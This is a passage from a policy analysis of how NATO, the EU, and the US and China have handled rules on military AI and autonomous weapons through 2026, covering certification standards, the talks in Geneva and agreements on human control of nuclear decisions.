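| Bias mitigation | Take steps to minimise unintended bias |

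Much of this reappeared in the American declaration. NATO calls the principles "a baseline for Allies" and wants them to help forces work together. The principles cover every type of AI, but they do not prohibit any weapon or specify how much control a person must have over an autonomous one.

In October 2022, NATO defence ministers endorsed a plan on autonomy and created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which draws its members from governments, universities, companies and civil society. The board's job is to help allies put the principles into practice, for example by working out what "reliability" means for a particular kind of software.

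NATO leaders approved a revised AI strategy in July 2024, after generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, had become a priority. The revision kept the six principles. At the time, NATO published only a summary with few details, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024).

### From a principle to a drone

Suppose a company wants to sell NATO armies a drone that recognises armoured vehicles. The company can learn from the reliability principle only that its customers want testing. A technical standard could require it to test the drone in snow, in smoke and under jamming, and to report how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. A defence ministry could then refuse to buy any drone that had not met the standard. Officers would have to learn the drone's limits, avoid using it in untested conditions, and report its failures.

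NATO has finished only the first of these steps.

| Step | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Principle | Adopted in 2021 and still in place |
| Technical standard | Work began in February 2023; NATO's public timeline does not record a finished standard |
| Purchasing requirement | Left to each government; NATO plans "standards of approval" and a marketplace for tested counter-drone systems |
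| Practice | A testing campaign for uncrewed systems began in Latvia in March 2026; little public evidence of changes in how armies use AI |

The review board started work on a certification standard at its first meeting, on 7 February 2023. The standard was supposed to be "user-friendly", include quality controls and help companies and institutions check that new projects complied with international law and NATO's values. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gives the end of that year as the deadline. Nearly three years after the deadline, the timeline on NATO's website mentions the start of this work but not its completion. The board may have written guidance for internal use, but companies couldn't use that to design their products.

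This delay counts against the claim that like-minded groups do well on rules worth following even if no one else does. Testing is probably the best example of such a rule. NATO's members quickly agreed to test their systems, but they seem to have had much more trouble agreeing on how. One likely reason is that a logistics program and a targeting system need very different tests. The technology was also changing fast. ChatGPT had been released only ten weeks before the board first met.

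NATO has had less trouble producing policies. Nguyen (2024), who advised NATO headquarters on data and AI, listed seven initiatives on AI, data and related technologies from 2021 and 2022 alone in the May 2024 presentation *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*. Allies can adopt a policy without agreeing on how many errors are acceptable, but they have to agree on that to design a useful test.

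### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

More recently, NATO leaders have concentrated on getting technology to their forces faster. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, they endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which aims to bring new products into service within 24 months. The plan is meant to help governments buy faster and "accept risk". It also calls for NATO standards of approval that would give buyers more confidence in the products.

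In Ankara in July 2026, NATO leaders agreed on measures to help newer suppliers expand production, including a public list of what allied forces need. They also launched NATO's Drone Edge, a plan to invest more than $40 billion over five years in defences against drones. The plan includes a marketplace where allies can buy systems that are "NATO-tested" and "NATO-compatible", and it aims to increase the number of drone operators fivefold by the end of 2027.

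The marketplace is probably the closest NATO has come to requiring systems to pass a test before they can be sold. Whether it promotes responsible use will depend on what the tests cover. A system might pass because it shoots down drones reliably and connects to allied radars, even if its operators cannot tell why it chose a target.

The plan to train so many new operators in 17 months also makes the principles more urgent. New operators are likely to need more help from software, and they will have less experience with its mistakes. NATO's description of the Ankara decisions mentions pilot training but no new requirement to teach people about automation bias.

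### The case for NATO

Allied armies expect to fight together, so a mistake by one country's software can affect the others. If a Polish drone sends a target to a German artillery battery, the German officer has to decide how far to trust the drone. Under a common standard, the officer would know what tests the drone had passed. Otherwise, the officer would have to trust the Polish army's judgment or check the target again, which may take too long.

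Bekkers, Bumpers and Tucker found that interoperability, the ability of different forces to work together, was a persistent concern at a 2025 workshop on military technology in NATO. Participants worried that allies' systems might not work together if each ally developed too much AI of its own, and that a lack of common standards could hold back innovation. The workshop may have leaned towards adoption, since the US mission to NATO supported it and a Palantir executive was on its main panel. But the participants' concerns about standards give even people who mainly want faster adoption a reason to support common tests.

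Allies can also test together. By March 2024, a NATO agency that helps start-ups had a network of 182 test centres in 28 allied countries. In June 2025, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a letter of intent to create a network of "innovation ranges", and the one in Latvia launched the testing campaign of March 2026. A small army that cannot afford to test a drone in Arctic cold could use another country's results, and NATO's existing procedures for exchanging secrets would help allies share them.

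Sharing would still have limits, because an ally might hide a weakness to protect its arms exports, and a company may own the data needed to understand a failure. But NATO's 32 governments would probably learn more by swapping partial results than by working separately.

A common standard would also reach many suppliers at once. A company is more likely to redesign a product for 32 possible customers than for one, and it might sell the same version to countries outside NATO. Safer designs could then spread without negotiations with the countries that buy them. The effect would be weaker in countries that build their own systems or buy them from Russia or China.

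GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* argues that a "responsibility by design" approach, similar to the one in the A Coruña text, could give NATO and the EU a common baseline, and Bekkers and colleagues report a similar view. Twenty-three countries belong to both organisations. The EU can pass laws and fund defence industries, while NATO is better at setting standards and coordinating informally. If EU funding depended on a NATO certificate, for example, companies would have a strong reason to obtain one. This would require a NATO certificate to exist and governments in both organisations to agree to use it.

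### The case against

NATO exists to defend its members and deter their enemies. On its website, it says its technology work aims to maintain its "technological edge and military superiority". It still has a real reason to work on safety, since unreliable weapons are bad for deterrence. But when safety and speed conflict, an organisation with that purpose is likely to favour speed. The workshop's main panel agreed that NATO had to take risks to keep its edge, and thought the alliance's purchasing procedures were too slow.

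An Atlantic Council report on military AI in NATO shows why this pressure is strong. It predicts that over the next decade AI will become central to how the alliance fights, makes critical decisions and deters its rivals. It also warns that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation. A government could take that as a reason to slow down, but one that expects its enemy to use AI anyway may decide that slowing down is too dangerous.

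NATO's rules do not bind its enemies. This matters little for rules on testing and training, but if NATO gave up a type of autonomous weapon, the allies nearest to Russia would have the most to lose. Five of them have already left the Mine Ban Treaty for much the same reason.

American policy has also moved away from what NATO agreed. Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder argue in *Europeanising NATO* (International Centre for Defence and Security, 2026) that the alliance's unity on AI always depended on American leadership. European governments assumed that the United States would follow the agreed principles and that its AI-enabled weapons would therefore comply with them. Under the second Trump administration, the US "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy while competing with China.

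The three researchers, who wrote for an Estonian think tank, want Europe to be able to use military AI without the United States. Their criticism carries more weight because they oppose neither NATO nor military AI. If they are right, a European ministry can no longer assume that an American system meets the principles just because the US endorsed them. It would have to test the system itself or ask the supplier for proof. A certification standard would have helped, since it would not have depended on the good intentions of whoever was in power in Washington.

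The problem is difficult to fix because NATO decides by consensus, and the ally most likely to block stricter rules is now the most powerful one, the US. The US cannot remove the existing principles alone, but it can keep them on paper and disregard them in practice.

Divisions among allies predate the current US administration. *Artificial divide*, an older study from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, found that Washington wanted to join forces on AI against China but that Europeans had little interest. It suggested cooperating on military uses outside combat, where agreement might be easier. This may be sensible for NATO, but it would leave out most of the uses that worry people. The German Marshall Fund (2026) describes many European governments as weighing the benefits of cooperating with Washington against the risks of depending on it.

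Finally, countries outside the alliance may see anything NATO writes as a bloc position. Russia already makes this complaint about REAIM, where NATO has no formal role, and would presumably object even more to a NATO text.

NATO has largely avoided this problem by letting its ideas be presented under other names. The American declaration included much of the content of the alliance's principles and attracted some governments that were not US allies, though not China or Russia. This suggests that a text based on NATO's ideas can attract outsiders when its commitments are things they might do anyway, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a finished NATO proposal for limits on weapons.

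### Five allies in Geneva

NATO members did not negotiate as a bloc at the CCW conference in November 2026 or in the expert group before it. Automated Decision Research lists the United States, Britain, Canada, Norway and Türkiye among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert group's March session, but the five wanted different things.

| Country | Binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2026 | 2026 REAIM text | US declaration by November 2023 |
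|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed them and proposed voluntary guidelines | Did not endorse | Wrote it |
| United Kingdom | Resisted them, according to two EU diplomats | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Türkiye | Resisted them, according to the same diplomats | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Canada | Not among the countries those diplomats named | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Norway | Cited the negotiating mandate for a 2003 protocol as a model | Endorsed | Had not endorsed |

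The US set out its reasons in a working paper on 4 November (described in Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It argued that governments could adopt voluntary rules faster than a treaty and update them as technology changed. It also wanted to avoid separate legal regimes that would apply only to countries that ratified a treaty. In its view, nobody had shown that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate, and using autonomy well could reduce the danger to civilians.

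Separate regimes are a real concern for an alliance whose members fight together. But NATO has dealt with this before, since most members joined the Mine Ban Treaty and the United States did not. This split is inconvenient, but it has not stopped joint operations.

The argument about speed is weaker, given how long NATO has spent on a voluntary certification standard. Even when such rules are announced quickly, it can take a long time to turn them into something an engineer can use. The claim that autonomy may protect civilians also depends on evidence from testing. That is a good reason to agree on tests, but not to rule out binding limits.

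According to unnamed diplomats cited by Stanciuc, Britain and Türkiye had both endorsed voluntary commitments but resisted binding ones. Türkiye (2024) called the CCW "the right forum" in a working paper for the convention's members. It could hold that view and still oppose a treaty, because any member can block one there.

Norway was more willing to negotiate, as it had been when it led the talks on cluster munitions. NATO membership evidently does not prevent a government from working for a weapons treaty. Belgium, another member, helped propose the one-year timetable for a CCW protocol.

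Canada's position on binding rules is less clear. It helped lead one of the American declaration's working groups, but the EU diplomats did not name it among the countries resisting binding rules in November. It has also put some effort into practical measures. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, its defence department and SIPRI organised a briefing on buying military AI responsibly during that month's CCW session.

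The allies' positions were too far apart for NATO to bring a common treaty proposal to Geneva. Any text acceptable to both Norway and the United States would have had to leave the main question open. As a result, the allies also did not arrive with a joint position that they could change only if all 32 governments agreed. Norway and Belgium were free to support negotiations and could have joined a treaty without American permission.

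### Who endorsed the REAIM text

The alliance was more united on voluntary measures. In early July 2026, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed 24 of NATO's 32 members as having endorsed the A Coruña text. The other eight were the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

Fear of Russia does not seem to fully explain which allies endorsed the text. It might explain the absence of Poland and the Baltic states, all of which also left the Mine Ban Treaty. But Finland left that treaty too and has a much longer border with Russia than any of them, and it endorsed the text, as did Norway, which also borders Russia. Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia did not endorse it, though none of them borders Russia.

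The American absence may have mattered more. Of the seven other missing allies, all except Poland had endorsed the American declaration by November 2023, so they presumably did not oppose testing and training in principle. Delegates in A Coruña said that tension between Washington and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign. These governments had further reason for caution in 2026, as President Trump tried to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to NATO member Denmark, and doubted the alliance's value. Countries that rely heavily on American protection may have seen little benefit in signing a statement that Washington had rejected.

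However, Poland and the Baltic states had sponsored the UN resolution on military AI a few months earlier, and the US also voted against that, so they were evidently willing to disagree with Washington in some cases. The REAIM text asked for more than the resolution did, so its content may have put them off. No single reason fits all eight countries, and for Montenegro and North Macedonia, which have small ministries, the explanation could simply be slow paperwork.

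Even without the US, NATO members made up more than half of REAIM's 45 endorsers, which helps explain why outsiders might regard it as a Western project.

The text could give those members a way around the American veto. Its advice on purchasing rules covers the step that NATO has left to each country. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Türkiye all endorsed the text, and all have large arms industries. They could agree on common tests with other willing allies and offer them to NATO later. American companies that wanted to sell to these countries would then have to pass the tests, whether or not the Pentagon used them. Participants in the workshop that Bekkers and colleagues describe similarly suggested that small groups such as AUKUS, the partnership between Australia, Britain and the US, could let countries adopt military AI at different speeds.

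## The European Union: a common position and 27 national policies

Unlike NATO, the EU can pass laws that its members must obey. It has done this for civilian AI, but its members' governments have kept most decisions about weapons for themselves. All 27 member states belong to the CCW, while the EU attends only as an observer. In 2026, Russia tried to restrict when the EU could speak. The member states disagreed that year about whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding.

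### What the EU can regulate

Under the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU cannot pass legislation on foreign policy, but its governments can adopt a common position. They normally need unanimity to do so, and they cannot switch to majority voting for decisions with "military or defence implications". A government that has doubts can abstain and let the others go ahead, or it can block them. Once a position is adopted, members must uphold it at international conferences.

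The EU can legislate on products sold in its market, and it used this power to adopt the AI Act. The Act does not cover AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a police force started using the same software, the Act would apply. In the preamble, lawmakers explained that international law was "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. They therefore left the subject to talks like those in Geneva.

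The exemption matters because the Act addresses several problems that are also concerns in military AI. Suppliers must design high-risk civilian systems to keep logs and to let a person oversee them and watch for automation bias, though not all of these rules apply yet. A company selling software that sorts job applications will have to make the software's decisions traceable, while the CCW's expert group left traceability out of its report on weapons.

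The clearest EU rule on autonomous weapons is a limit on what the European Defence Fund can finance. The fund began in 2021 with just under €8 billion for seven years, and it pays for joint research and development by companies from different member states. It cannot support the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. Officials screen proposals for ethical problems and can refer difficult cases to independent experts.

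This rule is binding, unlike anything agreed in Geneva on autonomous weapons, but its wording is narrow. A drone might qualify for funding if its operator could intervene, even if the army using it usually let the software decide. A weapon designed to attack vehicles might also qualify, although people may be inside them. The fund can pay for defences against autonomous weapons, and a company that cannot get EU money can still ask its own government for funding.

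The European Parliament has wanted to go much further. Its 2014 resolution on armed drones called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In September 2018 it voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, to urge governments to start negotiating a legally binding prohibition, and it made a similar appeal in 2021. None of these resolutions has legal force. On foreign policy, the Parliament can question governments and make recommendations, which they are free to ignore. It has more power over autonomous weapons through the Defence Fund, an industrial subsidy programme whose rules need its approval.

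### What the members could say together

In a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, the European Union (2025) gave autonomous weapons one paragraph out of ten. It insisted on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", supported the two-tier approach and expected the CCW to produce "concrete results by the end of 2026". It did not call for a treaty or even for negotiations. Eight countries outside the EU, including Norway and Ukraine, joined the paper.

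Another paper, dated two days later, was more ambitious. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted it on behalf of the 42 CCW members that considered the rolling text a good enough basis for negotiations. The 42 included 15 of the EU's 27 members, among them France, Germany, Italy and Spain, but the EU as a whole could not take the same position.

Underdal's law predicts this when every government has to agree. Poland and the Baltic states, which did not sign the second paper, had also abstained on Austria's UN resolution in 2024. But not every government that didn't sign was opposed. The Netherlands was chairing the expert group and presumably wanted to look neutral. Some other EU members may have changed their minds later, since Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 supporters by September 2026.

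Even the fifteen had not committed themselves to a treaty, because the paper they signed was about negotiating "an instrument", which could be voluntary. They split a year later, when the Review Conference had to decide what kind of instrument to work on.

| EU member | Before the Review Conference | At the conference in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol | Sought a binding treaty within a year |
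| Belgium | Warned against deleting text to get consensus | Sought a binding treaty within a year |
| Ireland | Stressed that most members wanted negotiations | Sought a binding treaty within a year |
| France | Open to negotiating "a future instrument" | Wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | Ready to negotiate an instrument | Wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |

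The first three had been worried about delay for some time. At the expert group's March session, Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions and said the group's work had to have some real-world effect, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). In September, Austria told the committee preparing the Review Conference that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. It also feared "a myriad of national approaches" to the law.

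France was more accommodating. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the French delegate supporting a mandate to negotiate but offering to work on any mandate that could win consensus. Italy hoped for "effective multilateral governance" and did not specify a legal form. Switzerland, outside the EU, wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments, so France's November proposal was not a purely French idea.

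Press accounts differ on how far France and Germany resisted a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, lists both among the countries that opposed a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Politico's account, which Stanciuc summarises, is more favourable to France, whose "hybrid document" would have had some binding parts. Germany's phrase left the legal status open. Both countries were less ambitious than Austria, but they did not go as far as Russia, which would not accept negotiations of any kind.

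The duty to uphold the EU's position did not prevent this split. Austria, France and Germany could all claim to be following the position, because it left open the question on which they disagreed.

### Who endorsed the REAIM text

EU members agreed more on voluntary measures. By July 2026, 22 of the 27 had endorsed the text from the A Coruña summit, according to the list published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia had not. All four EU members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) were on the list.

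The five missing countries had not signed the 42-state paper either. Seven others had endorsed the REAIM text but not that paper: Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Greece, Malta, the Netherlands and Romania. The remaining fifteen supported both. The EU therefore seems to have had a fairly large group willing to negotiate, a smaller one that was at least comfortable with voluntary advice, and a few eastern members that endorsed neither text.

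By November 2023, 26 of the 27 EU members had endorsed the American declaration. Fewer of them endorsed the text from the summit in Spain less than three years later. The likely reasons are the same as for NATO's members. The later text was more demanding, and relations with the United States had worsened.

### Russia's objection to EU statements

The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since the first Review Conference in 1995. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU often used its speaking time to condemn the war. Russia objected, and members have argued since 2023 about what the rules allow observers to do.

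The argument disrupted the convention's ordinary work. The annual meeting in November 2025 was cut from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025). Delegates skipped the general debate. Finding a chair for the Review Conference was also hard. The Eastern European states gave up their turn, and the non-aligned group, next in line, had no candidate. The Western group finally nominated Julian Thöni, the Swiss ambassador, in June 2026, five months before the conference. Varella was not surprised that few volunteered, because procedural objections had so often prevented debate on substance.

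At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia argued that the rules' chapter on observers gave organisations no automatic right to speak in plenary sessions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), a transcript of the opening session. Russia added that the chair of an earlier meeting on mines had suggested a compromise, but that EU countries in particular had not welcomed it.

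Russia nevertheless let the September meeting go ahead, on certain conditions. Thöni merely took note of them, and the meeting adopted its rules. By the November annual meetings on explosive remnants of war and on mines, Russia was asking for more.

| | Russia's conditions in September | Russia's conditions in November |
|---|---|---|
| When observers could speak | After member states, on each agenda item | In a single segment at the end of the day |
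| What they could say | Comments within their own field, with no accusations against members | "Non-politicised" statements |
| What would happen after a breach | The meeting would have to reconsider its rules | The whole segment would stop if any member complained |

On Friday 13 November, a Russian representative complained that the EU was still misusing its observer status "to politicise the discussion". Løvold reports that Ireland, which held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, replied that Russia's conditions would create "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Germany and other EU members argued that letting one delegation end the segment would "upend the powers" of the conference president.

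Some countries outside the EU also took its side. The United States and Panama objected to the conditions, and the United Kingdom said that moving observers to the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add". Their support made no difference, because Russia could withhold consensus however many states disagreed with it. Both annual meetings, held to review how countries were reducing the harm from mines, booby traps and unexploded weapons, ended without adopting an agenda.

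Diplomats failed to find a compromise over the weekend, and on Monday Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda as well. Members began talking informally, without observers.

Russia was targeting the EU, but excluding observers did more damage to others, because the EU's members could still speak for themselves. Observers also include humanitarian organisations, campaign groups and states that have not joined the convention, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Chair of Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations* (2026). In January, Robert in den Bosch had held a separate online meeting to hear their views on the draft. In November, many of the same people were outside the room while governments rewrote the mandate, and they learned some of what they knew about the talks from diplomats in the hallways.

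Non-member states also lost their access. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, reports that Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair on the last day over the exclusion of several of these states. Egypt has signed the convention but never ratified it, so it had no vote and few other ways to protest.

### Were the EU's statements out of place?

Russia had some grounds for calling the EU's statements political. The longest paragraph of the EU's 2025 paper was about the war in Ukraine. The EU demanded an unconditional ceasefire and accused Russia of lacking the political will for peace. The next paragraph was about the ceasefire in Gaza. These subjects are important, but a conference on particular kinds of weapons can do little about them.

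Other criticisms were within the convention's scope. The EU condemned Russia's use of antipersonnel mines and booby-trap-like explosive devices in Ukraine, and the CCW has a protocol on these weapons. It also complained that Russia had blocked discussion of incendiary weapons, which have their own protocol. A rule against accusing member states would make it very difficult for observers such as the EU and the Red Cross to point out that a member state was breaking the convention.

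Russia's proposed remedy was also out of proportion to the complaint. A president could tell a speaker to keep to the subject. Under the November conditions, one remark by the EU would have allowed Russia to silence every organisation still waiting to speak.

### What this says about blocs, and about Russia

Other groups of states also spoke in Geneva that year. In September, Brazil delivered a statement for 47 countries and Algeria delivered one for the African members. Russia does not appear to have challenged their right to speak for a group, and doing so would have been difficult because both countries are members of the convention. The EU was open to challenge because it spoke through its own delegation, which is only an observer.

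As a CCW member, Ireland could have read out the same statement. A restriction on observers would not have applied to Ireland, and the Red Cross and campaigners might have kept their seats. EU governments have reasons to dislike this solution, because their treaties make the EU's own diplomats responsible for representing it abroad, and giving way could encourage Russia to make the same demand elsewhere. Russia might also have found a different objection to the agenda. But the dispute suggests that a bloc should think about who delivers its message, especially in a forum where a state it criticises has a veto.

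It is less clear that the dispute prevented a treaty. Once the talks became informal, the EU could no longer make statements in them, yet Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate". If the EU's behaviour had been the main obstacle, Russia should have become more flexible after getting its way. The US also opposed a binding treaty, although it had defended the observers. The dispute took time and reduced outside participation, but Russia and the US would probably have resisted a binding mandate anyway.

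Russia's tactics were unusual even among the states that did not want a treaty. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was deliberately using up time, whereas American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. Russia also prevented a meeting about landmines from adopting its agenda, which it did not need to do to oppose binding rules.

Russia's complaint about the EU probably reflected real resentment of the criticism. The complaint dates from 2022, before the expert group received its latest mandate, and it disrupted meetings at which nobody was proposing a treaty on autonomous weapons. By November 2026, pursuing it also helped Russia delay negotiations it did not want, so Russia had little reason to settle.

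### What the EU can offer as a coordinator

The EU's members are large customers for weapons, having spent €343 billion on defence in 2024, according to the European Defence Agency. If they all refused to buy drones that lacked certain safeguards, many manufacturers would add them. The Defence Fund cannot achieve this alone, because its budget of a little over €1 billion a year equals only about 0.3% of what the members spend. It is also hard to tell whether the fund's rule on autonomous weapons has stopped anything, because companies are unlikely to apply for money they know they cannot get.

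Conditions on purchases would have a wider effect than conditions on research. In 2025 the EU agreed to lend its members up to €150 billion for defence equipment, much of it for joint orders. Governments could agree that software bought with EU support must record its decisions, or that it must let operators stop an attack. The members nearest to Russia might object to anything that slowed deliveries, but they would more readily accept a requirement to test equipment and keep records than a ban, since testing and records would benefit their own armies.

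EU officials and national governments have also recently written binding rules for AI. To draft the AI Act, they had to define AI, decide who was responsible for its failures and specify what a human overseer should be able to do. Similar questions divided the CCW's expert group. The answers would need changes for use in war, where an enemy is trying to deceive the system and a commander may have only seconds to decide. Still, negotiators, including those from smaller delegations, would have some tested legal language to start from.

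The EU could also help connect Western countries with non-aligned ones. The 42-state paper gives this idea some support, because its European signatories joined Pakistan, Nigeria, Colombia and many others in asking for negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Ireland then worked with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama on the proposal for a one-year timetable. In September, Panama also mentioned a joint paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore.

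But individual members built these connections, often by going beyond what the EU had agreed. The non-members that joined the EU's own 2025 paper were all neighbours or close partners, such as Iceland, Albania and Moldova. Brazil had more reason to work with Ireland, which wanted much the same thing, than with a bloc that had not decided whether it wanted negotiations.

### What a common position costs

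Officials from the 27 member states have to spend time agreeing on a text before they can discuss it with anyone else. On autonomous weapons, they produced a paragraph that added little to what most CCW members already accepted. A stronger text would have been hard to agree on because the eastern members were cautious and France and Germany were reluctant to settle on a treaty.

The weakness of the common position had one advantage. It spared the EU's members the "joint decision trap" in November, because none of them needed permission from the other 26 to act. Austria, Belgium and Ireland could push for a treaty within a year and then soften their demands overnight, while France offered its own compromise.

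A stronger common position would have taken away some of that freedom. If the EU had adopted Austria's view, France and Germany, two of Europe's largest arms producers, would have joined the countries demanding a treaty, and the US would have found it harder to argue that states with serious armed forces had doubts. But the EU needed unanimity, which made France's compromise a more likely basis for agreement than Austria's proposal. If the EU had agreed on that compromise, Austria, Belgium and Ireland would have had a duty to uphold a weaker text at the conference, and the group of seven might have lost all three before the talks began.

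## The United States and China: an understanding between two rivals

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the REAIM text in A Coruña, but they have reached two understandings with each other on military AI, neither legally binding. In November 2024 they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, according to the US treasury secretary, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, though China's official account of that meeting does not mention military operations.

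### One sentence from Lima

President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They did not define human control or arrange for either side to verify the other's compliance.

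According to the readout, the governments had prepared the way by holding a "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" and co-sponsoring each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

Two months earlier, China had rejected the REAIM text in Seoul, reportedly because of its clause on nuclear weapons. It may have accepted the Lima statement because the wording was narrower. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul clause covered all actions critical to that decision. China may also have found it easier to make a promise jointly with the United States than to sign a text that other governments had organised.

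### Why the two could agree

Only the two governments took part in the talks, so no one else could add conditions or ask for a wider subject. But the small number of participants cannot fully explain why they reached an understanding, because the same two governments have not agreed to limit autonomous weapons.

The United States and China also share a fear of starting a war by mistake. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes this paper and argues that both governments worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions even as they compete fiercely over the technology.

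Above all, the promise required little of either country. Sullivan said neither had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024). He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. The United States already had a broader policy. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reported that the US wanted a human "in the loop" for informing nuclear decisions as well as for carrying them out.

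This rule is worth keeping even if a rival ignores it, so the lack of verification matters less than it would for a ban on a useful weapon. A possible exception is a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders. It might want a system that could retaliate without them, and the other side could not know whether it had built one.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

The American promise remained in place after the change of president. In October 2025, under Donald Trump, the United States joined Britain and France in restating a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

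Direct US contacts with China on AI became more prominent in September 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Xi then visited the White House, where he and the US president discussed AI. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. After each meeting, the two sides described the results differently.

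| Meeting | What American officials reported | What China reported |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents | The countries can continue their dialogue on AI, and AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes | The countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks, and AI must always stay under human control |

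"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Lonergan classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI and include no verification or enforcement.

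The Shenzhen understanding would go further if both sides treated it as a commitment. Bessent described it in a television interview the day after the meeting, saying, "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains only the general remark that AI should stay under human control. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

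Even on Bessent's account, the understanding would allow most autonomous weapons. A general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets, because a human would have been involved in launching the operation. A single drone strike might not count as "major". This latitude may be why Washington could accept the understanding in the same week that it was resisting binding rules in Geneva. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

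The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The software that advises the president

The Lima statement leaves open what AI may do before a human decides. Suppose a satellite detects bursts of heat over an ocean. One program classifies them as missile launches, another predicts where the missiles will land, and a third ranks possible responses. An officer summarises these results for the president, who has a few minutes to choose. The president makes the decision, as the statement requires, but bases it mostly on the software's analysis.

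According to the European Leadership Network (2025), all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) are considering AI for functions that could directly or indirectly affect nuclear decisions. They want to replace ageing equipment and avoid falling behind their adversaries. National promises of human control do not exclude AI from nuclear command altogether, although people sometimes describe them as if they did.

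RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* explains why such software would be hard to trust. Engineers have little data to train it on, so a program that did well in simulations could still fail in a real crisis. An enemy might secretly corrupt the training data so that the program ignored certain threats. Automation bias could also be worse under the pressure of a nuclear alert. The near-boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 involved no nuclear decision, but it showed how a chatbot's mistake could bring the two countries close to a confrontation even though humans were in charge throughout.

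The American, British and French promises deal with this better than the Lima statement because they cover actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as to executing it. It would still be hard to say which actions are critical. For example, a program that sorts satellite images may seem like routine office software, and its importance may become clear only after it misses something.

### The General Assembly's version

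In July 2025, Mexico began consulting other governments on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect attacks, help plan responses and transmit orders. The text took note of the Lima statement and the British and French promise, and urged other countries to make similar ones. It demanded "human control and oversight" over these systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI would not by itself start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

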